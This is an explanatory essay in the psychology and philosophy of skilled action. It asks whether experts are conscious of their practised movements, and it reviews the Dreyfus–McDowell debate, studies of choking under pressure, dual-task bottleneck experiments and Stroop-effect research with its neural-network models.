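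Dennett and Kinsbourne pointed out that both accounts predict the same reports and the same guesses, and can agree about what happens where in the brain. People can't settle the matter by introspection either, since a forgotten experience and a missing one leave the same impression. Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that the accounts differ only in wording. In their theory, the brain revises its interpretation of events in many places at once over hundreds of milliseconds, and there is no single place or moment at which a content becomes conscious. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether a revision came before or after the content became conscious.

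This argument applies less well to Armstrong's driver, because Dennett and Kinsbourne restricted it to very short intervals. They accepted that over longer periods people can distinguish a false experience from a false memory. If a surgeon altered someone's brain on Monday so that they remembered a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, everyone would agree that they had not seen her on Sunday. Like the party, a long drive involves a longer period than the flash. If drivers could correctly describe the last bend when a passenger asked at random moments, but not half an hour later, that would be good evidence that they forget.

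But the passenger's question, like an interruption at the piano, might itself have made the driver conscious of the bend. The dispute would then be about the second or so between the bend and the question, where the argument is stronger. The pianist's case always involves a short interval, because a fast note may last only a tenth of a second.

The claim that "no evidence could decide" is strong, even for such short intervals. Researchers might find a kind of brain activity that occurs in every clear case of conscious sight and in no clear case of unconscious sight, and then look for it after a masked flash. Dennett could answer that they had used reports to pick out the clear cases, so the activity might show only that a person would soon be able to report something. This is a serious difficulty, but it only makes the question hard to answer. To show that the question is meaningless, Dennett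 needs his further claim that nobody can be conscious of a stimulus without believing that they are. Anyone who accepts Block's distinction between experience and access will probably reject that claim.

Osborn and Blackmore (2006) tried to test Dennett's idea that what people were conscious of depends partly on how someone asks them. Seventeen people played a driving game set in Edinburgh while listening to a recording of *The Hitch Hiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Sixteen times in 20 minutes, either a light on the screen or a buzzer in the headphones prompted them to say what they had just been aware of. If the prompt shaped the answer, the light should have produced more answers about driving. But 58% of answers after the light concerned driving, compared with 55% after the buzzer, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result doesn't support Dennett's idea, though a light and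 a buzzer may be too similar to affect the answers much. It also doesn't show that people who mentioned the story had no experience of the road, because the instructions asked what they were concentrating on or conscious of thinking about, which encourages people to name only the main thing.

### The road, the destination and the feet

Saying that a driver is conscious of driving can mean that he is aware of the situation, such as a lorry braking in front of him, of his goal, such as stopping in time or getting home, or of the movements that achieve the goal, such as pressing the pedal with his foot. He might remember the lorry vividly but be unable to describe how he moved his foot.

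Armstrong's driver seems to have lost all three, so he is a poor model for most skilled people. The pianist who talks while she plays probably still hears the tune and knows which piece she means to play. Baars would agree, so evidence that experts are aware of the situation or the goal does not count against him. To contradict him, defenders of the fourth view have to show that experts are also aware of the practised details of their movements.

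### Dreyfus and McDowell on absorbed action

In *Response to McDowell*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2007) described what he called absorbed coping, in which an activity goes so well that the person doesn't deliberate about it or monitor it. Athletes call this being "in the zone", but Dreyfus thought it happens to everyone on a good walk or in a good conversation. As people get up to leave a room, their hands are already adjusting to the shape of the door handle, though they don't see it *as* a door handle. A chess grandmaster told Dreyfus that under extreme time pressure he sometimes found his arm making a move before he could take in the position.

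Dreyfus distinguished such actions from reflexes because they respond to the situation, can succeed or fail, and can be stopped by the person performing them. But he denied that the person experiences a self performing them. He quoted Jean-Paul Sartre's remark that "there is no I" while Sartre is running after a streetcar. Sartre admitted that he could not help putting himself into the scene when he remembered it later. If Sartre was right, memory can add to an experience as well as lose parts of it, so even a skilled person's detailed recollection may be inaccurate.

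Dreyfus allowed that there is always an "I" who plans and starts the overall action, such as going for a walk. He was much less clear about whether people experience the movements that make it up. Zahavi (2012), in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, collected Dreyfus's conflicting statements. In some places Dreyfus wrote of mindless experiencing, or of a felt pull to act. Elsewhere he compared the skilled person to a pilot following a radio beacon that gives a signal only when the plane strays, and wrote that on course "there is no experience at all". He also likened Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers. Zahavi asked how anyone could describe what absorbed coping is like if it is unconscious. Zahavi himself held that anyone who experiences their coping at all has some awareness of themselves in it, which requires neither reflection nor language. Dreyfus's work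 therefore offers only uncertain support for the fourth view. His claim that consciousness is involved only when the brain detects something going wrong is very close to Baars's position.

The philosopher John McDowell replied that people's rational and conceptual capacities are at work even when they act without reflecting. The concepts need not be general, as when someone notices that a hammer is too heavy for a particular job. McDowell also held that every action contains an "I do", whether or not the person attends to it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mind, Reason and Being-in-the-World*, he thought that acting in flow posed no difficulty for his account. Dreyfus objected that people who sometimes use a capacity don't necessarily use it all the time.

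The objection is fair, since being able to say what you are doing when asked does not prove that you were already conceiving of it that way. But McDowell's claim is about which capacities shape an action, not how much of it a person feels. Even if he is right, a person could act with the goal "I'm catching this" in mind while feeling very little of what each finger does.

### Experts who think while they act

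Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also reports Dreyfus's claim that experts can't generally give reasons for their actions. That claim is easier to check. The philosopher Barbara Montero (2016), in *Thought in Action*, argued that the conscious mind is important in expert action. By experts she means people who have practised deliberately for around ten years and still want to improve, so her claim does not cover tying shoes or, probably, Armstrong's driver. She follows the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who thought people stop improving once a skill becomes automatic. Most people tie their shoes no better than they did years ago, but might get faster or make a neater bow if they concentrated.

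Montero described a small experiment in The Brains Blog's *How Fast Can You Think?*. She asked four strong chess players to think aloud during games in which each player had one minute for all their moves. The players expected thinking aloud to slow them down too much, but they talked almost without stopping about possible moves and replies, beat slightly weaker opponents and lost to slightly stronger ones. All four felt they had played at least as well as usual.

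This is some evidence against Dreyfus's claim about reasons, although there were only four players and Montero relied partly on their own opinion of their play. She also suggested that talking might have made them conscious of thoughts that would otherwise have stayed unconscious. The players talked about the board and their plans, and choosing a good chess move doesn't require feeling how the hand holds the piece.

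Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, proposed that automatic and cognitive processes work together in almost every skill, an arrangement they call meshed control. Automatic processes handle much of the detail of a movement, while cognitive processes adapt the action to its circumstances. A mountain biker, for example, can choose a line between two rocks without working out how far to bend each elbow. The division can shift from moment to moment, and an expert's attention may move quickly from strategy to a fine detail of movement and back.

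A field study of mountain biking supports part of this. In *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, Christensen and Bicknell followed a learner who had to cope with major changes in technique and equipment. They argued that the rider's adjustments were too large to be automatic, yet too quick and complex for the cognitive processes that older theories describe. But Christensen and his co-authors don't equate cognition with deliberate, conscious reflection. Their theory explains how a rider can control movements flexibly, but it doesn't settle how much of that control the rider experiences.

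### Whether attention to movement harms performance

The choreographer George Balanchine is supposed to have told a dancer, "Don't think, dear; just do." O'Grady (2016) sets this remark beside similar advice from baseball in *Thought in Action*, her review of Montero's book. Many psychologists similarly think that experts who attend to their movements disrupt processes that practice has made automatic, and that this is why people sometimes "choke", or perform badly under pressure. Dreyfus used the same idea against McDowell, arguing that if people were always monitoring themselves implicitly, attending to their actions would not make them perform worse.

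The best-known experiments give people a second task that directs their attention. Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain review several of them critically in *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*. In 2004, Rob Gray had people swing a bat at a virtual baseball while tones sounded at random moments. In one condition they had to say whether the tone was high or low, and in another whether the bat was moving up or down when they heard it. Experts batted worse when judging the bat's movement but coped well with judging the tones. Novices showed the opposite pattern. Sian Beilock and colleagues found much the same when footballers dribbled a ball through a slalom course and had to report which side of the foot had just touched it.

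Gray also put the expert batters under pressure by offering them $20 if they improved by 15%. Their batting got worse, but their judgements of the bat's direction became more accurate. Their judgements of the tones did not change, so they had apparently shifted their attention to the swing and not just become more alert. *Links Between Attention, Performance Pressure, and Movement in Skilled Motor Action* lists four aspects of movement that change with attention: variability, coordination between joints, economy and control strategy.

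Montero replied in The Brains Blog's *Choking Under Pressure* (2016) that these tasks may direct attention to the wrong things. A batter doesn't normally need to announce which way the bat is moving, so the task may be disruptive because it is unfamiliar. She cited a study by Suss and Ward in which expert shooters shot as well when asked to monitor their trigger finger as when they focused on something unrelated to shooting. This suggests that some attention to movement is harmless, although comparing two extra tasks can't show that shooters do as well with either one as they do normally.

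Christensen and colleagues doubted that the experiments explain real choking. Identifying a tone is a mild distraction compared with the fear of failing in public, so an expert who copes with tones might still choke from worry. They also found that similar experiments had produced contradictory results. In a small diary study that Montero cites, elite athletes often dealt with stress by trying harder and paying more attention, and rated this more effective than other methods.

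Attention probably harms some skilled movements under some conditions. This is weaker evidence about consciousness than Dreyfus supposed, because people can be dimly aware of something without monitoring it. Someone walking downstairs may feel each step, yet stumble if they try to study how their feet land. The experiments show what happens when experts start paying close attention to a movement, but not what the experts felt before then.

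### What elite athletes and dancers describe

Terrien, Huet and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting and analyzing pre-reflective self-consciousness underlying ongoing performance optimization in elite athletes*, studied two windsurfers from the French national team. The windsurfers sailed side by side for 2 minutes and 40 seconds to compare their speed. Their boards rise above the water on an underwater wing, and to stay up, the windsurfers had to keep adjusting the sail and the weight on their feet. The researchers filmed the test, then played them the video and asked them to relive it and describe what they had been aiming for, doing, feeling and noticing. Both described attending to several aspects of their sailing and repeatedly judging how well it was going.

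This is closer to real expertise than hitting virtual baseballs, and it includes the athletes' efforts to improve their technique. But a speed test encourages riders to think about technique, and the video could have helped them reconstruct movements they had not noticed. Terrien and colleagues also assumed that lived experience accompanies high performance and that athletes can describe it in such interviews. Their study can therefore suggest what the experience is like, but it is poor evidence that the riders had it during the test.

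Dancers have more reason than most people to notice their movements, because the movements are the point of the performance. Fitch and Barnstaple (2024), in *Dance as mindful movement*, cite a study in which ballet dancers reported focusing mainly on their own bodies. Yet Fitch and Barnstaple believe that heavily practised movements normally become mostly unconscious, and that expressive dancers deliberately become conscious of the details again. A dancer can also go through the same steps mechanically, paying them little attention.

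On this account, experts can be aware of their movements only when they attend to them. If the fourth view is right, a dancer who performs mechanically also feels the steps. Fitch and Barnstaple's evidence doesn't rule this out, because they base their claim that practised movement is mostly unconscious largely on theories of motor learning, not on reports from dancers interrupted mid-routine.

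## Does practice remove the limit on doing two tasks at once?

Experimenters can test Baars's theory by measuring how much two tasks interfere, which does not require asking people to remember what they felt. If practice removes a skill from the limited-capacity workspace, the skill should stop competing with other tasks. A pianist who knows a piece thoroughly should be able to play it while talking, and do both as well as she does either alone.

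### The delay to a second response

Suppose someone has to say whether a tone is high or low, and a moment later sees a letter and has to press the right key for it. The closer together the tone and the letter are, the longer the person takes to press the key, though the spoken answer is often no slower. Psychologists call this the psychological refractory period effect. C. W. Telford, who reported it in 1931, compared it to the brief period after a nerve impulse when a neuron is hard to excite again. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, reviewed evidence that it occurs when people respond with many combinations of hands, feet, voice and eyes, and even when one signal is a sound and the other a picture.

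Pashler's explanation is a central bottleneck, a stage that can serve only one task at a time. People can perceive the second signal while they are still working on the first, but they cannot choose two responses at once. Suppose that in each task a person takes 150 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 200 to choose a response and 100 to make it, so that either task alone takes 450. In the first task, the person is choosing a response from 150 to 350 milliseconds, and the second choice cannot start until then. Counting from the first signal, the times in milliseconds are:

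| Second signal appears | Person has perceived it | Second choice starts | Second response | Response time from second signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 350 | 650 | 600 |
| 100 | 250 | 350 | 650 | 550 |
| 150 | 300 | 350 | 650 | 500 |
| 200 | 350 | 350 | 650 | 450 |
| 500 | 650 | 650 | 950 | 450 |

In the first four rows, the second response comes at the same moment no matter when the second signal appeared. Each millisecond cut from the gap between the signals therefore adds a millisecond to the second response time. Experimenters often find nearly this pattern.

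The model also predicts which kinds of difficulty cause delays. Pashler compared the bottleneck to a bank with one teller. A customer who chats to the teller holds up the next customer, but one who counts the money slowly afterwards does not. The next customer can also fill in a deposit slip slowly without losing time, as long as the teller is still busy. In one of Pashler's experiments, people made three keypresses instead of one in the first task, which is like counting the money slowly. They finished that task about 489 milliseconds later, but their second response came only 64 milliseconds later. Making the second signal fainter, which is like filling in the deposit slip slowly, had less effect when the two signals came close together.

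Retrieving something from memory also seems to be subject to the bottleneck. When people's second task was to recall the second word of a memorised pair, the recall had to wait for the first task. An answer that comes from memory is automatic in Logan's sense, but it may still compete with other tasks.

### How far practice reduces the cost

Most of this evidence came from people with only modest practice. In 1976, Elizabeth Spelke, William Hirst and Ulric Neisser had two people read stories while writing down dictated words. After some weeks of practice, both could read at their normal speed while writing, and could also sort the words by meaning. *Attention in our digital ecosystem* lists this among experiments in which two tasks happen at the same time. But reading and writing go on for minutes and leave many short gaps, so the two people may have become good at switching between the tasks.

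Tasks with a single quick response leave less room for switching between tasks. In 1999, Mark Van Selst, Eric Ruthruff and James Johnston gave six people 36 sessions of practice in a refractory period experiment with one spoken and one manual response. The delay in responding to the second task shrank to about a ninth of its original size but did not disappear.

Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, suspected that some of the delay came from the usual instructions, which tell people to give priority to the first task. The researchers asked eight students to treat both tasks as equally important, and paid them for speed. The students said "one", "two" or "three" to a low, medium or high tone and pressed one of three keys to match the position of a letter O. After five sessions, with about 2,000 trials of each task, they were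 almost as fast at each task when doing both together as when doing it alone.

In 2002, Eliot Hazeltine, Donald Teague and Richard Ivry trained nine people on very similar tasks but withheld three of the nine possible combinations of tone and position. People later did just as well on these combinations as on the ones they had practised, so they had not simply learned to treat each pair as a single signal.

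Strobach, Liepelt and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of extensive dual-task practice on processing stages in simultaneous choice tasks*, also found that costs fell steeply, but in their first experiment, with eight people, significant costs remained. These are the costs in milliseconds, early and late in practice:

| Experiment | Response | Early cost | Late cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Selst and colleagues | Second response | 353 | about 40 |
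| Schumacher and colleagues | Naming tones | 121 | 11 |
| Schumacher and colleagues | Pressing keys | 46 | 4 |
| Hazeltine and colleagues | Average of both | about 50 | about 10 |
| Strobach and colleagues | Naming tones | 185 | 60 |
| Strobach and colleagues | Pressing keys | 83 | 20 |

Differences in payment may explain part of the disagreement. Schumacher and colleagues based the target times for two-signal trials on how fast people had been with one signal, which may have encouraged extra effort when both appeared. Strobach and colleagues set separate targets for the two kinds of trial. They also left out single-signal trials mixed in with two-signal trials, because people preparing for two tasks don't provide a fair baseline. They cited a 2004 paper by Michael Tombu and Pierre Jolicoeur on this point, *Virtually No Evidence for Virtually Perfect Time-Sharing*, but despite its title they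 counted it among the studies in which interference disappeared completely or almost completely. The baseline does not explain the result for Schumacher's students in the first table entry, because their final slowing of 4 and 11 milliseconds was measured against blocks of only one task.

When Schumacher and colleagues returned the same students to the standard procedure and told them always to answer the tone first, the large delays came back. They concluded that people can postpone a task as a strategy, without any fixed bottleneck. Instructions can evidently make people postpone a task, but this does not rule out a bottleneck as well.

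The effect of practice also varies between people. In another experiment by Schumacher and colleagues, 11 new students had a less natural pairing of positions and keys, which made the two tasks about equally slow. After six sessions, five students were almost no slower when both signals appeared, two were moderately slower, and four were still about 170 milliseconds slower. The researchers attributed these differences to cautious and daring ways of scheduling the tasks. But the students who were slowest at single tasks also tended to be slowed most by doing both (a correlation of 0.81), which would also make sense if their choices still took long enough to interfere with each other.

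### A bottleneck that causes no delay

Practice may shorten the time each task spends in the bottleneck until the two tasks seldom need it at the same moment. Psychologists call this a latent bottleneck. For example, suppose a practised person takes 50 milliseconds to register the position of a circle, 130 to register a tone, and 50 to choose each response. If both signals appear together, the person chooses which key to press for the circle between 50 and 100 milliseconds, and which word to say for the tone between 130 and 180. The first choice ends before the second begins, so neither task is slowed, although the person still cannot make two choices at once.

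These times come from *Learning to Achieve Perfect Timesharing*, in which Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne simulated Hazeltine's experiments with ACT-R, a computer model of the mind based on Anderson's theory of rules. ACT-R can run only one rule at a time, so at first one task has to wait for the other. After practice has merged the rules, ACT-R needs only one rule to choose each response, and that rule takes about 50 milliseconds to run.

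The simulation might seem to depend on a lucky difference in timing between circles and tones. In a second experiment, however, Hazeltine and colleagues made the circles harder to distinguish, so that both tasks took about equally long. Anderson and colleagues calculated the cost they should expect if people took 130 milliseconds on average to register either signal. They assumed that each time varied independently and evenly between 65 and 195 milliseconds. Call the tasks A and B. Task B has to wait only if the person registers its signal less than 50 milliseconds after registering A's. There are two cases:

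- The person registers A between 65 and 145 milliseconds, with probability 8/13. The probability of registering B within the next 50 milliseconds is 5/13, and the average wait is then 25 milliseconds.
- The person registers A between 145 and 195 milliseconds, with probability 5/13. The probability of registering B in the time that remains is 2.5/13 on average, and the average wait is 33.3 milliseconds.

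Adding the two cases gives the expected delay:

(8/13 × 5/13 × 25) + (5/13 × 2.5/13 × 33.3) ≈ 8.4 milliseconds

Hazeltine and colleagues had observed an average of 10. A strict bottleneck can therefore produce delays so small that an experimenter might easily miss them, even when the timing is unfavourable.

The model made a riskier prediction about another of their experiments, in which one signal sometimes came 50 milliseconds before the other. A head start for the tone should make the two choices coincide more often, so that people answer the tone more slowly even though it came first. People took 14 milliseconds longer to name it, close to the predicted 12. The model also predicted a 7-millisecond effect on the key presses, which did not appear. Anderson and colleagues suspected that their model was wrong in some details, and mainly wanted to show that the results were compatible with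 a bottleneck.

Other experiments support the idea that practice shortens the stages. Strobach and colleagues describe one by Ruthruff and others in which some people practised both tasks together for eight sessions, while others practised only the first or only the second. Practising the first task alone reduced the delay to the second about as much as practising both. A bottleneck would produce this result, because someone who chooses the first response sooner can choose the second sooner.

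Strobach and colleagues changed parts of the tasks after practice to find out which stages had become faster. Most of the improvement was in choosing responses, with some in perceiving the tones. When they changed the timbre of the tones, people named them 114 milliseconds more slowly when doing that task alone, but only 89 milliseconds more slowly when doing both tasks. The slowdown may have been smaller with two tasks because part of the extra time for perceiving the tone overlapped with a wait for the bottleneck.

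In 2009, Paul Dux and colleagues scanned people's brains as they trained on two tasks. They concluded that training had sped up processing in the prefrontal cortex rather than diverting the tasks to other parts of the brain.

Torsten Schubert, Roman Liepelt and Tilo Strobach (2025) reported three experiments with up to 12 days of practice. People pressed a key to show the size of a circle and said whether a tone was high, medium or low. According to Leonhardt (2026), in *Psychology*, a statement from Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg, people became faster at both tasks, but even very small changes to the tasks then made them slower and less accurate. Schubert concluded that the brain learns to arrange the steps so that they no longer interfere with each other, rather than running them fully in parallel. The slowing alone is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the new tones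 in Strobach's experiment also slowed people who were doing only one task. Stronger evidence would be a change that caused extra delay only when it made the two choices happen at the same time.

### Practised tasks that avoid the bottleneck

A latent bottleneck should cause delays again if a person combines a practised task with a slow, unfamiliar one. In the earlier timeline, the first task occupies the bottleneck until 350 milliseconds. If the person perceives the second signal by 200 milliseconds, the second choice has to wait 150 milliseconds, even if practice has made that choice almost instantaneous. If the practised task does not wait, it has apparently bypassed the bottleneck.

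In one such test, 20 young adults and 12 older adults practised saying whether a tone was high or low for six sessions, with no other task. They then did this as the second of two tasks, after an unpractised visual one. The vast majority of the young adults bypassed the bottleneck, but at most one of the older adults did. The older adults may have lost the ability to make the task automatic, or may have preferred to do one task at a time. The result for the young adults is some of the best evidence that practice can do more than speed up tasks that are still done one after the other. *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* lists bypassing the bottleneck and shortening the choice of response as separate ways to eliminate the loss in performance from doing two tasks at once.

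Interference that remains after practice does not prove that there is still a bottleneck, either. In *What causes residual dual-task interference after practice?*, Ruthruff, Hazeltine and Remington (2006) tested people who had already practised two tasks together. Some had to pair signals and responses in less natural ways, such as pressing keys for sounds and speaking in response to pictures. Some interference remained in all four experiments, but the researchers found no evidence that a bottleneck was causing it. They suggested that it may instead come from competition between the information the two tasks use.

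Ruthruff and colleagues also objected that nobody could ever rule out a bottleneck that lasts a negligible time, so proposing one has little scientific value. They thought such short stages especially implausible in two of their experiments, where people took over 400 milliseconds on average to respond. The objection is fair against a bottleneck that can be made as short as needed to fit the data, but weaker against ACT-R, whose 50-millisecond rules led to predictions about when delays should occur.

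The evidence suggests that practice helps in more than one way. Most people get faster at choosing each response, and some seem to learn to do a very simple task without going through the bottleneck. Most everyday skills are harder to free from it. Anderson and colleagues thought that practice could in principle let people do almost any task by applying a few quick rules each time, but that a complex task would require learning an overwhelming number of rules.

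### Tasks that share representations

Jonathan Cohen, Sebastian Musslick and their colleagues give a different account, which centers on the competition that Ruthruff and colleagues suggested. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues argue in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* that two tasks interfere when they need the same representations for different purposes. A representation here is a set of units in a brain or neural network whose activity stands for something, such as the sound of a word. On this account, people do demanding tasks one at a time to prevent such conflicts, not because the mind has only one central processor.

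In an experiment that L. H. Shaffer published in 1975, people could repeat speech aloud while copy-typing a written text after a little practice. But typing the speech while reading the text aloud was virtually impossible, even after extensive practice. Both combinations involve listening, looking, speaking and typing. In the first, however, people can use the sounds of words for one task and their spellings for the other. In the second, they have to turn sounds into spellings to type what they hear, and spellings into sounds to read aloud, so each task needs both representations. Reading interfered severely in this combination even though it is a standard example of an automatic process.

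If shared representations cause so much trouble, it may seem odd that people have them at all. The answer the researchers give is that sharing makes learning faster, since what a person learns in one task also helps in others. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, worked out when separate representations are worth the slower learning. In their model, a learner earns one unit of reward for each correct response. A learner with separate representations can do all the tasks at once. One with shared representations has to do them in turn, and loses C units on the second task, 2C on the third and so on. If every trial has two tasks and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the two strategies are equally good when

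2 / (2 − C) = S(shared) / S(separate)

where S is the probability of success with that strategy, added up over all the trials.

Suppose C is 0.5, and the learner masters the tasks after about 200 trials with shared representations but 600 with separate ones. Over 1,000 trials, sharing yields about 800 × 1.5 = 1,200 units of reward, and separation about 400 × 2 = 800. Over 3,000 trials, sharing yields 4,200 and separation 4,800. Sharing is therefore better for learning something new unless there will be a great deal of practice. Sagiv and colleagues found that over a wide range of settings their simulated learner kept to sharing for its quicker rewards, even though separation would have been better in the long run.

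This could explain why a skill starts out controlled and becomes automatic only after long practice. The model assumes the shape of the learning curves, so it cannot show that people learn this way. Artificial networks provide some support. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) reports the same trade-off in deep networks for more complex tasks, and shows that training a network on tasks one at a time or together can control whether it shares representations between them.

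The account also fits the practice experiments fairly well. Naming tones and pressing keys to indicate positions have little in common, and people learned to combine them within a few sessions. But researchers have to establish which representations two tasks share before they measure the interference, or they could explain any result afterwards. Musslick and colleagues do this in simulations, using a network's representations for single tasks to predict which ones it can combine, but this is much harder to do for human skills.

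### What interference can show about consciousness

Practised tasks that barely interfere with each other seem to support Baars's view that the details of a skill leave the workspace. If the bottleneck is only latent, however, each practised response still passes through a limited stage, just more quickly. If that stage is the workspace, the pianist's choice of finger might still be broadcast for 50 milliseconds or less, which Baars thought might be too brief to report. His view fits better with the young adults who seemed to bypass the bottleneck altogether.

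Both interpretations assume that the bottleneck and the workspace are the same thing, but there are reasons to doubt this. The bottleneck mainly limits how people choose responses and retrieve memories. Even a beginner is usually more aware of the signal and the response than of how they chose between the keys. People can also perceive much while the bottleneck is busy. Pashler had people look for a green T among green Os and red Ts in a brief display while they responded to a tone. They did almost as well when the two tasks overlapped as when they were far apart in time. They may have seen the T consciously while they were still choosing a response to the tone, in which case people can become conscious of something while the bottleneck is busy. But they did not have to report the T quickly, so they may have become conscious of it only after choosing that response.

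Interference between two tasks does not prove that a person is conscious of them, because two processes could disrupt each other by sharing representations even if the person is aware of neither. Shaffer's typists could hardly combine reading aloud with typing from dictation, but this does not mean that they were conscious of turning letters into sounds. If playing the piano still slows a pianist's conversation, the two tasks share something, but it need not be the workspace.

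Doing two tasks at once can also affect what people remember. Hensen, Koch and Hirsch (2026), in *Visual-manual response selection produces dual-task interference in auditory-verbal memory encoding*, had people respond to a visual signal and memorize an item they heard shortly after it. People later recalled fewer of the items that came 300 milliseconds after the signal than of those that came 700 milliseconds after it. Choosing a response apparently interferes with storing what a person hears at the same moment. If the same is true of touch, a pianist who is choosing her next words may fail to store which finger she just used, even though she felt it move.

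## Does skilled reading run against the reader's will?

Practice can make a task easier to do alongside another, but it can also make the task hard to avoid doing. Reading is the standard example. Literate adults who glance at a short, familiar word seem to read it even when they don't mean to. Psychologists have tested this in hundreds of experiments in which people would do better at their assigned task if they didn't read the words.

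### Naming the ink of a colour word

In the Stroop task, people have to name the ink colour of a word such as "green" printed in red. John Ridley Stroop published it in 1935, and *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* (MacLeod, 1991) reviews his work and several hundred later studies. Stroop's participants took 63.3 seconds on average to name the colours of 100 solid squares, but 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 words that spelled other colours. The ink made little difference when participants read the words aloud, which took 43.3 seconds with mismatched ink and 41.0 with black. MacLeod repeated both experiments in 1986 and found much the same pattern.

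Researchers now usually time each item separately. In *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) report that people typically take 350 to 450 milliseconds to read a colour word and 550 to 650 milliseconds to name a patch of colour. A conflicting word slows colour naming by about 100 milliseconds, while a matching word speeds it up by about 20 to 50.

The experimenter has told people to ignore the word, and reading it slows them down, so they presumably don't read it on purpose. In 1975, Michael Posner and Charles Snyder explained the results by assuming that reading is automatic and colour naming is controlled. On their account, the word produces a competing answer even when nobody wants it, whereas the ink produces one only when a person decides to name it. Other researchers turned this reasoning into a general test. If one process was faster than another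 and interfered with it, but not the reverse, they called the faster one automatic and the slower one controlled. Some textbooks went further. *The Stroop effect and the myth of automaticity* (Besner, Stolz and Boutilier, 1997) quotes one that declared the processes behind the effect "not open to control".

Reading speed alone can't explain the effect, although it would be a simpler explanation. People read faster than they name colours, so the word's name is ready first and could get in the way. If this were the cause, giving the colour a head start should reverse the effect. Margrit and Wilhelm Glaser tried this in 1982, but the colour did not interfere with reading even when it appeared 400 milliseconds before the word. MacLeod and MacDonald, in *Interdimensional interference in the Stroop effect*, describe another test, in which words appeared upside down and backwards. People read these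 words considerably more slowly than they named the ink, yet the words interfered with colour naming as much as normally printed words do.

Stroop also found that practice at naming ink colours could briefly disrupt reading. Over eight days, people practised naming the ink colour of words that spelled out a different colour, and their time for 50 words fell from 49.6 seconds to 32.8. Afterwards, they took 34.8 seconds to read such words, up from 19.4 before the training. By a second test, their reading time had fallen back to 22.0 seconds.

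### Teaching people colour names for shapes

Researchers cannot easily vary how much adults have practised reading, and children who read better are usually also older. In 1988, Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar avoided both problems by teaching adults a new skill. Participants learned to call four unfamiliar shapes "green", "pink", "orange" and "blue". The shapes were white during practice. In the tests, a shape called "blue" might appear in green, and participants had to name either the shape or its colour.

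| Practice with each shape | Did the colour slow shape naming? | Did the shape slow colour naming? |
|---|---|---|
| 72 trials (day 1) | Yes | No |
| 504 trials (day 5) | Yes | Yes |
| 2,520 trials (day 20) | Little or not at all | Yes, strongly |

On the first day, people named shapes over 100 milliseconds more slowly than colours, and colours interfered with naming shapes but not the reverse. By the twentieth day, shapes interfered with naming colours instead. Cohen and colleagues report that people were by then slightly faster at naming shapes than colours, but MacLeod writes that shape naming never became the faster task. If MacLeod is right, the reversal is further evidence against the race account.

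The general test gives contradictory results for colour naming. Colour naming is slower than reading and suffers the interference, so it should be controlled. But it is faster than naming the shapes on day 1 and causes the interference, so it should also be automatic. Yet people were naming colours in the same way in both cases. MacLeod and Dunbar concluded that tasks lie on a continuum of automaticity, and that interference depends on how far apart two tasks are on it. *Stroop interference depends also on the level of automaticity* (2019) makes a similar point in its title about the task that suffers the interference.

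According to *Does a non practiced cognitive automatism withstand the test of time* (2023), MacLeod and Dunbar found that the new habit also persisted after practice stopped, much as people trained to read inverted text could still do so more than a year later.

Twenty days of practice with four shapes is still very different from a lifetime of reading. In 1998, MacLeod gave people five or ten days of practice at naming colours. Words then interfered less with colour naming, but colours did not start to interfere with reading. Ardi Roelofs has also argued that colours and shapes interfere with each other in a fundamentally different way from colours and words. The shape experiment shows convincingly that practice can change the direction of interference, but it is weaker evidence that reading and colour naming differ only in the amount of practice people have had.

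### A network with two pathways

Cohen and colleagues built a small neural network to show how practice could produce these results without two kinds of process. One pathway runs from the ink colour to the spoken answers and another from the word to the same answers, each through a layer of intermediate units. During training, the program compared the network's answer with the correct one and adjusted the connections to reduce the error. The researchers trained the network on words ten times as often as on colours, so the connections in the word pathway became stronger.

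An intermediate unit adds up its inputs and converts the total, x, into an activity level between 0 and 1:

activity = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each unit has a fixed input of −4, which keeps it almost inactive. Attention is simply an extra input of +4 to every intermediate unit in one pathway. This brings the total to 0, where the curve is steepest and a signal has the most effect. After training, the connection from the red ink to its intermediate unit had a strength of 2.20, and the connection from the word "red" to its own unit had a strength of 2.63. Leaving out random noise, these are the activity levels before and after a signal arrives:

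| Task | Signal | Total input | Activity before | Activity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the ink | Ink (attended) | −4 + 4 + 2.20 = 2.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Name the ink | Word (ignored) | −4 + 2.63 = −1.37 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Read the word | Word (attended) | −4 + 4 + 2.63 = 2.63 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Read the word | Ink (ignored) | −4 + 2.20 = −1.80 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

When the task is to name the ink color, the ignored word raises activity by 0.18, nearly half as much as the ink color does (0.40). During reading, the ignored ink color raises activity by only 0.12, compared with 0.43 for the word. The word pathway also has stronger connections from the intermediate units to the answers, which widens the gap. If the ignored word conflicts with the ink color, it supports the wrong answer, and the network takes longer to accumulate enough evidence for the right one.

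In this network, the same word produces an activity of 0.93 with attention and 0.20 without it. Because some of the signal gets through regardless of the task, an ignored word can delay the answer, though it doesn't determine it. Reading is therefore involuntary here, but it still depends heavily on attention.

Cohen and colleagues then added a third pathway for shapes and trained it for as many trials as MacLeod and Dunbar's participants had. The direction of interference reversed in the network too. But the network was at first much slower than people at naming shapes, so they added a slower, indirect route from shapes to answers to represent the general-purpose methods people can apply to a new task immediately. As practice strengthened the direct route, the network relied on it more. The model therefore explains the interference by differences of degree, but it fits the learning times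 only with a change from one route to another, much as in Logan's theory.

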